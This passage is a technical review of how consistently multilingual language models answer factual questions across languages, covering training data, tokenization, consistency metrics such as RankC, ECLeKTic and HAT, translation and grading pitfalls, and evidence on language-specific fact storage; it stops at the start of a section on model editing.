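# Cross-lingual consistency of factual knowledge in multilingual language models

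## Background: how a multilingual model comes to answer factual questions

A multilingual language model is a single program that reads and writes many languages, and its answer to a factual question often depends on the language of the question. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models correctly name Saudi Arabia as Rashed Al Shashai's country when asked in Arabic, but fail when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right.

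The models in that study are now old, and the largest had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights). *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that larger models answer more everyday questions correctly, but that several with more than 20 billion parameters still vary noticeably from one language to another.

The Al Shashai case is odd because the model answers the question correctly in Arabic but not in English, even though it uses the same weights for both. The possible causes of the English error depend on how a model acquires facts and how it produces an answer.

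### Training text, tokens and scripts

Developers train a language model by collecting a very large body of writing, cutting it into short pieces called tokens, and having the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns factual knowledge through these adjustments, without anyone entering the facts one by one. If "The capital of France is" usually continues with "Paris" in the training text, the weights shift until the model gives "Paris" a high probability after those words.

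Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone. Closed-book questions test this knowledge because the model gets no documents or search tool. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) also distinguish closed-book systems from those that look up relevant passages before answering.

The training text is very uneven across languages. Most developers do not publish each language's share, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the shares by having open-weight models generate random text and counting the languages in it. The estimated shares are strongly skewed toward English. Exact counts exist for *MrBERT* (2026), an encoder (a model that fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it). Of its 6.11 trillion training tokens, 4.12 trillion are English, about 524 billion are Spanish and just under one billion are Welsh, which is more than 4,000 English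 tokens for each Welsh one. The amounts also differ widely among other languages. The training mixture in *TokEval* (2026), which imitates ordinary datasets, has a 266-fold gap between Russian and Tamil.

Researchers call the amount of text available in a language its resource level. A language with a lower resource level can still have more text about a particular fact. Arabic has far less text than English, for example, but it may well have most of what anyone has written about Al Shashai. Arabic would then be the source language for facts about him, meaning the language in which they mainly appear, and English would be a target language, meaning another language in which someone asks for them.

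Tokens determine what text two languages visibly share. Before training, developers fix a vocabulary of frequent character strings, commonly around 100,000 or more. A common word may be one token, while a rare name is split into several. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) built one such vocabulary for eight languages. In it, English "university" and Spanish "universidad" share the token "universi". Russian "Наша каша" and Polish "Nasza kasza" sound nearly identical and both mean "our porridge", but they share no tokens because Russian uses Cyrillic script and Polish uses Latin. Only English and Spanish had meaningful overlap. It was at or near zero for Russian and Polish, Tamil and Malayalam, and even Hindi and Urdu, whose speakers understand each other in conversation.

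Raw counts of shared tokens can give a very different impression. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) found that 61 percent of the running tokens in its Arabic data also occurred somewhere in its English data, compared with 99 percent for Spanish. That count includes every shared token, whatever it means, whereas Zhang and colleagues corrected for punctuation, rare tokens and passages that mix languages. In Arabic and Chinese, the shared tokens that keep their meaning are often English words that appear in the text. So two languages with different scripts may share many tokens but few that would help link a fact in one language to the same fact in the other.

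The Arabic and Latin spellings of a name enter the model as unrelated strings, and the model has to learn from context that they refer to the same person. Models sometimes fail to make this kind of connection. Aggarwal and colleagues show an example in which Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, mistook the French city of Dijon for "De Janeiro" when the question was in Hindi.

### From question to answer

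The model turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-3-70B). In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier positions into each vector, and a further step transforms each vector separately. By the last layer, the vector at the last position has to combine "capital" with "France" in a way that favors "Paris". Researchers can read out the intermediate vectors, called internal representations, and compare those for an Arabic question with those for its English translation.

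After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. One complete run from question to scores is called a forward pass. The model then chooses a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The choice usually involves chance. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the user or developer picks. Drawing a token according to these probabilities is called sampling. A low temperature exaggerates differences: an answer twice as probable as its rival at *T* = 1 becomes four times as probable at *T* = 0.5. At a temperature of zero the model, by convention, always produces the top-scoring token.

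This is why one question can get several answers, and why a single answer can mislead. Suppose a model gives "Saudi Arabia" a probability of 0.55 and "Egypt" 0.35 when asked in Arabic, but 0.40 and 0.45 when asked in English (invented numbers, treating each country as one token). At temperature zero, the model always answers "Saudi Arabia" in Arabic and "Egypt" in English. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature would produce both answers in both languages. Aggarwal and colleagues worked at temperature zero. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) instead describes drawing ten answers at each of two temperatures, 0.8 and 1.2, and using each answer's frequency as a proxy for its probability. The variation among such repeated answers is called the response variance.

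Developers can change the weights after the main training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make a model follow instructions, and it can shift behavior far beyond those examples. Model editing changes only a few weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Someone might edit a model in English so that it names Lyon as the capital of France, and then ask for the capital in Turkish. If the model also answers Lyon in Turkish, it presumably uses some of the same weights for both languages.

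### Accuracy, agreement and transfer

To compare languages, researchers usually write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), because they can translate it piece by piece. A template turns the triple into a question or a sentence with a gap. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) used templates such as "[X] was born in [Y]", with the subject filled in and the object left for the model to supply. By translating the template and the names, researchers can test the same fact in dozens of languages.

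Such a test can measure accuracy, agreement or transfer, which the literature does not always distinguish. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in one language. Agreement is the share that it answers the same way in two languages. Transfer occurs when the model can use a fact in one language that it learned from text in another. The invented answers below illustrate the difference between accuracy and agreement.

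| Question | Correct answer | Answer in English | Answer in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| Capital of Canada? | Ottawa | Ottawa | Toronto |
| Capital of Turkey? | Ankara | Istanbul | Izmir |

Accuracy is 50 percent in English and 25 percent in Swahili. The answers in the two languages match 50 percent of the time, but half of those matches are the same mistake about Australia. If the English answer about Canada changed to Toronto, agreement would rise to 75 percent, while English accuracy would fall to 25 percent.

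Language models can give consistent answers that are wrong. Fierro and Søgaard tested an early model, mBERT, on rephrasings of the same fact within a single language. Its answers were about equally consistent in English and Japanese (53 and 52 percent), but its accuracy was 35 percent in English and 15 percent in Japanese. Part of the Japanese consistency came from the model repeating one frequent wrong word. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case across languages. After a method for raising agreement was applied to a model called Aya, its agreement score on four-option questions rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to roughly chance level, because it almost always picked the same option letter whatever the question.

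Transfer is harder to establish than accuracy or agreement because it concerns where an answer came from. A model that correctly names the capital of France in Swahili may not have transferred the fact from another language, since the Swahili training text probably mentions it somewhere. The cross-lingual gap, the drop in accuracy when a question moves from the source language to a target language, suggests that transfer is incomplete. To show that a fact did transfer, a researcher has to control the training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which the Persian training text no longer mentioned the people and things in the questions. On facts available from English text, the model scored 39.9 percent in Persian, against a floor of 26.0 percent, so some knowledge had transferred but most had not.

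### Differences that are not failures

Some factual questions have different right answers in different places. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) collected 44 such questions, including ones about the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age, the end of the tax year and the name of the first president. They tested 32 models on these questions in 12 languages, with correct answers for 49 places. A model that gives one emergency number in Japanese and another in Italian may be answering correctly. But language is only a rough guide to where the asker lives, since French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries.

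Agreement across languages on these questions should raise suspicion. In languages other than English, the models included the American answer about 50 percent of the time, but overlap between American and local answers would account for only 26 percent.

Customs vary in the same way. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip in a restaurant, where the usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. A name can also suggest different things to different readers. *XLQA* (2025) includes the example of a question about how long it took to build the "Twin Towers". Zhang and Choi estimated that about 16.5 percent of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used English collection, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them. For example, the first COVID-19 vaccine that "our government" authorized was Pfizer's in Australia and AstraZeneca's in South Korea. A fair test of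 consistency has to leave such questions out or score them against local answers.

Translation can also change the question. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined human translations of a standard set of school mathematics problems. In the German version, "every second glass" at a reduced price had become "each additional glass", and a Tuesday had become a Thursday. The scoring program also misread French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English on the original data, but only 1.2 points lower once the questions were corrected and the program read answers more accurately.

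Those were mathematics problems, and a short question about a person's country probably leaves a translator less room for error, but translation errors also affect tests of other subjects. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied machine-translated tests that also covered general knowledge and science. One Danish item asked about a shorter time where the English had a shorter distance. Translation errors were associated with accuracy losses of about 6 to 8 points, even after controlling for whether the model could solve the English original. Some errors are easy to find. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports that comparing the numbers in nine translations of each item exposed four substantive errors, one of which had reduced accuracy to zero in Bengali and Chinese in one round of the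 test. The same check would miss a mistranslated word or a garbled name.

### Four explanations

Many disagreements between languages remain even when the question has one right answer and the translation is sound, and researchers have offered four explanations. The model may store facts separately for each language, so a fact it learned from Arabic text was never stored for use in English. It may instead have a shared store that is hard to access from some languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) takes this view, in which a fact can be accessible in one language and latent in another. The model may also favor the same answer in both languages but with less confidence in one, so its answers in that language vary more. Finally, the training sources may disagree, and the model may reproduce the claims in each language's sources. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) documents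 facts that one language edition of Wikipedia contains and another omits, and facts on which two editions conflict.

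## How agreement across languages is measured

Testing these explanations requires a measure of how much a model's answers agree across languages. Researchers have used several, and the same change to a model can raise its score on one and lower its score on another.

### Shared correct answers

The oldest measure still in use counts the correct answers that two languages have in common. Jiang and colleagues applied it to mBERT in 2020:

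$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of facts right in both languages}}{\text{number of facts right in at least one}}$$

Their highest value was 34 percent, for English and Dutch, according to Qi, Fernández and Bisazza's *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). mBERT is long out of date, but the measure is still used. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) applies it to Indian languages and to text that mixes languages.

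Overlap does not count shared mistakes as agreement. It can also rise when accuracy falls. In the invented table of capitals above, only France is right in both English and Swahili, while France and Canada are right in at least one, so overlap is 50 percent. If the English answer about Canada changed from Ottawa to Toronto, overlap would rise to 100 percent, although the model would have lost a correct answer. Unequal accuracy also limits overlap. A model that is right on 35 percent of facts in English and 15 percent in Japanese cannot score above 15/35, or 43 percent, even if every fact it gets right in Japanese is also right in English.

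Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, used the same ratio because they had no feasible way to decide whether two wrong answers in different languages meant the same thing. Their test has 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions about locally relevant topics, such as a singer little known outside Sweden, and translators put them into English. The overlap between correct answers to the original questions and to their English versions was highest, at 0.46, for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models answered about 34 percent of questions correctly on average. At that accuracy, correct answers that fell at random in each language would overlap by about 0.2 (own calculation), so 0.46 is well above chance. Some of the excess may arise only because certain questions are easy in every language.

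### Rankings of candidate answers

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza wanted a measure that credits shared mistakes and does not depend on accuracy. Their RankC score compares how a model ranks a fixed list of candidate answers in two languages. For "Steve Jobs worked for", the ten candidates include Apple, Nintendo, Germany and the BBC. The model's probabilities put the candidates in order, once per language. For each *j* from 1 to the number of candidates *N*, P@*j* is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for one question is

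$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

and RankC is the average over all questions. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the ranking dominates.

With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The paper's example asks for the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian when the question is in English, and Italian, Russian, English when it is in Spanish. The two rankings share their top candidate, one of their top two, and all of their top three, so the score is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. The shared top answer counts in full even though it is wrong. If the rankings had instead differed only in the order of their first two candidates, P@1 would be zero and the score would drop to about 0.33.

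RankC never reaches zero, because both rankings contain the same candidates and the last term is therefore always a full match. For two random rankings, the expected value of P@*j* is *j*/*N*, so they score about 0.16 on average with ten candidates and about 0.47 with three (own calculation). Qi, Fernández and Bisazza point out that with ten candidates, a model that gives the same top answer in both languages to every question must score at least 0.63.

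To compare language pairs fairly, the paper introduced BMLAMA, a set of 6,792 facts in the same 17 languages, with an average of just under ten candidate answers per fact. A second version has 3,070 facts in 53 languages. The average score was 32 percent for XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large, and 25 percent for BLOOM-3b, a model with 3 billion parameters. BLOOM-3b's score was about nine points above that of random ranking. If its ranking below the top answer were random, a score of 25 percent would correspond to the same top answer in both languages on roughly 22 percent of questions, compared with 10 percent by chance (also this report's own calculation).

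The paper also concluded that larger models are more accurate but hardly more consistent. Between the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, and one with 7.1 billion, accuracy rose from 21.1 to 27.8 percent and RankC from 23.1 to 26.3 percent. This comparison covers a narrow range of small models from one family, so it is weak evidence about current models. RankC does seem to measure a real property of the models tested, since pairs of languages with more shared vocabulary scored higher and edits made in English spread mainly to the languages that scored high with English.

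RankC is still used, for example in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026). It requires the model's probability for every candidate, which is unavailable for many commercial models. It is also not fully independent of accuracy, because with ten candidates, a model that ranks the right answer first in every language scores at least 63 percent however it ranks the others. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* makes the same point about consistency in general, and describes a statistical test for whether consistency rose more than the gain in accuracy would produce.

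### Matching answers and chance

A more direct method is to collect one answer per language and count the matches. With more than two languages, researchers can count matches in several ways. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) defines three measures. Soft consistency is the share of language pairs whose answers match, hard consistency is the share of questions on which the answers in all languages match, and mode frequency is the average share of languages with the most common answer. Suppose a model's answer is Ottawa in four languages and Toronto in a fifth. Six of the ten pairs match, so that question contributes 0.6 to soft consistency, 0 to hard consistency and 0.8 to mode frequency. Researchers could thus describe the same answers as mostly consistent or as inconsistent, depending on the measure they use. Hard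 consistency also tends to fall as researchers add languages, even if the model stays the same.

The same paper corrects for chance with Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement among several raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching pairs, and $P_e$ is the share expected if each answer were drawn at random from the model's overall mix of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction matters most for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model picks option A 97 percent of the time in two languages, regardless of the question. Its answers will match about 94 percent of the time, but its kappa will be about zero. This is close to what happened to Aya, the model whose agreement score rose while its accuracy fell to chance level. A raw match rate would count that failure as better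 agreement, but kappa would mostly correct for it.

When a model writes its answers freely, a measure of agreement has to count "Argentina" and "アルゼンチン" as a match. In *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, Xing, He and colleagues (2024) used a separate program to turn answers in any language into vectors, then averaged the similarity of the vectors across 12 languages. GPT-3.5 scored 0.706 and Bloomz-7b 0.414. The correct answers, compared with their own translations, scored 0.849, which is the practical maximum. It is less clear how low the score falls when answers disagree, since two different football clubs presumably have fairly similar vectors. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 placed Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain in English and Spanish, but still at Barcelona in Chinese and Japanese. A similarity score could easily understate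 how much those answers differ.

### Questions from a single language's Wikipedia

None of these measures shows whether a fact transferred between languages, because a model may have learned it separately in each one. In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude such facts by using Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. For example, the Sarwadharma inscription, a Javanese artifact from 1269, has an article in only one of these, Indonesian. If a model can date the inscription when asked in German, it has probably transferred the fact.

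The team took 100 such articles per language from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia, each with at least 100 views that year. Google's model Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators then removed questions about general knowledge and added context that a foreign reader would need, so that "Ambev" became "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". After machine translation and further human checks, 384 questions remained, each in all 12 languages. Of these, 64 came from Hindi and only 16 from German.

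ECLeKTic, as later papers spell it, has two scores. The overall score is the share of cases in which the model is right in both the source language and a target language. The transfer score has the same numerator but counts only questions that the model got right in the source language:

$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{\text{number right in source and target}}{\text{number right in source}}$$

If a model is right on 50 of 100 questions in Indonesian, and on 30 of those 50 in German, its overall score is 30 percent and its transfer score is 60 percent. Any other questions it gets right in German do not count.

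In the original 2025 results, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, at 41.6 percent, and a transfer score of 65.0 percent. GPT-4o scored 38.8 percent overall and 67.0 percent on transfer. Open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did far worse, down to 1.6 and 17.2 percent for Olmo 2 7B. An April post, *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 52.6 percent overall and 77.0 percent on transfer. Across seven Qwen 2.5 models, the overall score kept rising with size, but the transfer score mostly leveled off at 14 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size raised it by only about 7 points. The larger models seemed to have learned more facts in the source language but to transfer only a slightly larger proportion of them.

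The design assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means little text on the subject in that language. But German web pages may well mention an Indonesian inscription that has no German Wikipedia article, and a correct German answer would then not require transfer. Goldman and colleagues also tried 964 questions from much-read articles that at least one of the 12 Wikipedias lacked. The models ranked almost the same, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8 percent, so obscure subjects do not explain the main result. The assumption about the models' training text remains untested because the training text of most of them is secret.

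### Adjusting for how reliably a model knows a fact

Random sampling can also lower the transfer score when a model loses no accuracy between languages. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half of its attempts in both Indonesian and German. When it is right in Indonesian, it will be right in German only half the time, so the transfer score for this question is 0.5.

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula. Let *S* be the share of attempts at a question that are right in the source language, and *T* the share that are right in the target languages. If transfer is perfect, *T* equals *S*, and the expected transfer score is the average of *S*² divided by the average of *S*. If the values of *S* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those averages are 1/3 and 1/2, and the score is 2/3. The score approaches 1 only as the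 model becomes almost always right in the source language. GPT-4o's 67 percent therefore does not by itself show that a third of its knowledge failed to transfer.

The paper's alternative is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, or HAT:

$$\text{HAT} = 2\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s]\, ds$$

This averages the target pass rate at each possible source pass rate *s*, and weights every value of *s* equally, regardless of how many questions have it. The factor of 2 makes perfect transfer equal to 1. In practice, Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times per language, plotted target against source pass rates, and fitted a straight line through zero, whose slope is the HAT score. With a slope of 0.8, a model that answers a question correctly in half of its source-language attempts answers it correctly in about 40 percent of its target-language attempts.

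Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate, and this noise flattens the line a little. If pass rates were evenly spread, perfect transfer would score about 0.95 (own calculation). The effect seems small in practice, because one small model's score hardly changed when the team used 5, 10 or 20 attempts.

The table gives ECLeKTic results for some of the 20 models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, all in percent.

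| Model | Right in target languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.8 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

Progress with model size looks much slower when measured by the new score, HAT. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, accuracy in the target languages more than quadruples, while HAT rises from 48 to 64 percent, with no gain between the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions. Between the two GPT-OSS models, the transfer score rises by 7.5 points, while HAT rises by about 2, which is well within the margin of error. Part of the reason is that small models transfer knowledge better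 than their low accuracy suggests. They have little factual knowledge in any language, but they retain roughly half or more of it when the language changes.

Reasoning before answering can matter more than a model's size. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.7 percent on HAT when it could write out its reasoning first and 60.4 percent when it could not. This complicates comparisons between older and newer models, which may differ in how much they reason.

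The paper's evidence on progress over time is mixed. Bajpai and colleagues divided the models by whether their training text ended before January 2025 or later. The later group had a higher median HAT score on school mathematics (97.6 against 90.7 percent), a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (88.4 against 73.2) and ECLeKTic (75.0 against 65.2). They describe progress on ECLeKTic as stalled because a second method, which places some newer models in the older group if they fit its trend better, found almost no difference (68.7 against 68.3). "Stalled" seems too strong given the simpler comparison. But that comparison mixes training date with type of model, since the earlier group consists entirely of open-weight models and the later one includes all the Gemini and Claude models. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, is no longer current.

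HAT measures something narrower than its name might suggest. GPT-OSS 20B has a higher HAT score than Claude Opus 4.7, but someone asking in Hindi would probably get far more correct answers from Opus. Like the transfer score, HAT is based only on correct answers, so it doesn't show whether a model that fails in two languages makes the same mistake in both.

### Rejecting false statements

Almost all of these tests require a model to produce or select a right answer. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to judge whether statements in eight languages were true or false. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object with either a random item or a more plausible one.

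Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88 percent of true statements in Korean and 85 percent in German. It also accepted 70 percent of false statements with a plausible wrong object in Korean, compared with 42 percent in German. Its high score on true Korean statements therefore mostly reflected a tendency to call Korean statements true. A test with only true statements would have made that tendency look like knowledge.

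Qwen3-14B, by contrast, tended to reject statements. It accepted only 22 percent of true Korean statements, so its high rate of rejecting false ones is little evidence that it can tell the two apart. Either tendency can produce high agreement between languages, since a model that called everything true in all eight languages would be perfectly consistent. Kappa would correct for part of this, but it is safer to report results for true and false statements separately.

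The large gaps appeared in two small models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, and Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean or Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gap, but Gemini had also written the test sentences in every language, which may have helped it. SWORD is good evidence that ordinary tests can miss a difference between languages, but weaker evidence about how common such differences are in larger models.

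### Translation, grading and the choice of facts

Every measure so far assumes that the questions mean the same thing and are scored equally well in each language. The French mathematics case showed how badly this assumption can fail. Peter and colleagues also had to reword 22 of the 250 English originals. After their corrections, Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2 to 91.2 percent, mainly because the scoring program could now read Bengali numerals. Bajpai and colleagues used this corrected version, so their near-perfect mathematics scores are more credible than older reports of large gaps.

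MultiLoKo allows a direct comparison of human and machine translations of the same factual questions. Machine translation lowered the average score of all 11 models, by 2 to 34 percent in relative terms, and shifted some models' results in single languages by more than 20 points. The ranking of the models barely changed. A machine-translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but not for measuring how far Swedish lags behind English. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the relevant article in the source language, it scored 94.3 percent overall on ECLeKTic, so most of that benchmark's translated questions must be answerable as written.

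Scoring free answers is difficult because the right answer can take many forms. MultiLoKo requires an exact match with a listed answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8 percent on the English questions because its answers were not in a form the scoring program could read, and Hupkes and Bogoychev had to exclude it from their comparisons between languages. The usual alternative is to have another language model grade the answers, but such judges are inconsistent across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges in 25 languages and found that agreement across languages had an average kappa of about 0.3. Agreement was particularly poor in languages with little training text, and increasing a judge's size did not directly improve its consistency. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource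 Languages* (2026) lists studies that never compared their judge with human graders, or that reported its reliability only for all languages together. If a judge wrongly rejects more answers in Hindi than in English, the result will look like a failure of the tested model.

The judges in ECLeKTic have an easier job than most because they can see the correct answer or the source article. Bajpai and colleagues also took a majority vote of models from three companies, since a judge tends to favor models from its own family. They checked the vote on questions whose answer is a year, which a simple program can grade, and report over 99.9 percent agreement. Elsewhere in the paper, they report only 72 to 83 percent agreement for East Asian languages and attribute this to the program's trouble with number formats. Years are also the easiest answers to grade, and a judge can make a mistake much more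 easily on a personal name with three plausible spellings in Hebrew.

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge, but a model may guess or habitually favor one option. They may also measure a different ability from answering open questions. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method with the largest gains in consistency did not keep them when the model had to write its answers freely. Choosing consistently from a list is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer an open question consistently.

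Finally, the facts tested are a biased sample. A test that uses the same facts in every language needs names for people and places in all of those languages, and such names exist mostly for famous people and places. Of the 788 million facts in the copy of Wikidata used for SWORD, only 2.1 million, or about 0.3 percent, had labels in all eight of SWORD's languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza acknowledge that BMLAMA's facts probably favor the Western world. Famous facts are also the ones a model is most likely to have read in many languages, so Goldman and colleagues argue that such tests can make models look more consistent than they are. ECLeKTic has the opposite bias because it selects facts that should be hard to find in more than one language. The choice of facts can also affect accuracy. In MultiLoKo, GPT-4o's scores on locally written questions and on questions translated from English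 differed by as much as 22 points for some languages.

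## The view that each language has its own store of facts

The first explanation is that a model learns a fact separately in each language, from text in that language. Training gives some reason to expect this. An Arabic sentence about Rashed Al Shashai trains the model to continue Arabic text about him. It does not directly reward the model for giving the same answer in English, and a model with billions of weights may well have room for several copies of a fact. The model's answers about the capital of France would then agree across languages because text in all those languages mentions Paris, while its answers about Al Shashai would differ because mostly Arabic text mentions him.

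If each language has its own store of facts, a model should recall a fact best in the language with the most training text about it, and changing its answer in that language should not affect its answers in other languages.

### Facts asked in their own language

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the first of these predictions. They describe their test as 10,000 facts, but it consists of about 800 questions, each in 13 languages. The questions ask which country a city, artist, landmark or politician belongs to. Each language is paired with one country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia and Swahili with Kenya. If *a* is the share of wrong answers when the question is in the language of the country concerned, and *n* is the share in other languages, the paper's two main scores are

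$$\text{recall} = \frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a+n+1}-\frac{1}{3}\right), \qquad \text{transferability} = 2\left(\frac{1}{|a-n|+1}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Both run from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Errors in the country's language (%) | Errors in other languages (%) | Recall | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4 | 9.9 | 0.835 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2 | 16.5 | 0.742 | 0.783 |
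| Llama-3-8B | 4.6 | 25.8 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.0 | 45.8 | 0.463 | 0.473 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.7 | 66.0 | 0.247 | 0.524 |

All 14 models made significantly fewer errors in the country's own language. The error rates are more informative than the transferability score, which depends only on the difference between them. A model that was always wrong would get a perfect score of 1, and Llama-3.2-1B scores higher than Gemma-2-2B although both of its error rates are higher.

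Aggarwal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models often keep facts in language-specific "silos". But their design doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that models base their answers on the language of the question. The right answer to an Arabic question about a Saudi artist is the country most associated with Arabic, so a model that had no information about the artist could still answer "Saudi Arabia". Models do use such cues. In another of the paper's tests, Mistral-7B was given a statement that a man called Li Wei lived in Russia, but answered according to the origin of his name. Ruling out the simpler explanation would require counting how often models wrongly answer "Saudi Arabia" to Arabic questions about other countries.

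Multiple-choice questions about local knowledge are less open to this objection, because the language of the question doesn't reveal the answer. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, took such questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests and translated them into English with Google Translate. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78.1 percent of the Korean questions correctly in Korean and 67.6 percent in English, and the gap for the Chinese questions was just as large. All four main models did better on the Chinese and Korean questions in the original language, but two did better on the Arabic questions in English. Translation errors probably account for some of the lower scores in English.

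### How often the training text mentions a fact

If a model learns each fact separately in each language, its accuracy should depend on how often text in that language mentions the fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked this using OLMo-7B, whose developers published its training text and many intermediate versions. The study tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and, for each fact, counted the documents that mention both its subject and its object.

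The more documents a fact appeared in, the more likely the model was to answer correctly. The correlation between the logarithm of the number of documents and the probability of a correct answer was already 0.95 after 125 billion tokens of training, and was 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion. In Russian, the model was almost always right about facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

This is consistent with each language having its own store of facts, but the support is weaker than the correlation suggests. A fact that appears often in Korean text usually appears often in English text too, so its count in one language partly reflects its counts in others. Frequency also predicts single facts less well. Liu and colleagues chose the best frequency cut-off for each language and predicted a correct answer for every fact above it. The predictions were right for 84 percent of facts in Greek,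 82 percent in English and only 60 percent in Spanish. The model answered roughly 80 percent of the English questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time would have been almost as accurate for English.

In Korean, nearly all the wrong predictions (238, or a fifth of all the facts tested) came from questions the model answered correctly about facts below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such answers mainly to transfer from English. As evidence, they report that the model's internal representations of these questions were closer to those of the English versions than they were for questions about rare facts it got wrong.

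Some of these answers probably came from English, but others may not have. The cut-off was 402 documents for Korean and 3,485 for Arabic, so a fact could fall below it and still appear in many documents in that language. Many of the surprising successes were also about continents or religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess has a good chance of being right.

### Changing a fact in one language

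A model that gives London as Alan Turing's birthplace in both English and Hindi may store the fact once or separately for each language. Its answers would be the same either way, but editing the fact in one language can help distinguish the two cases.

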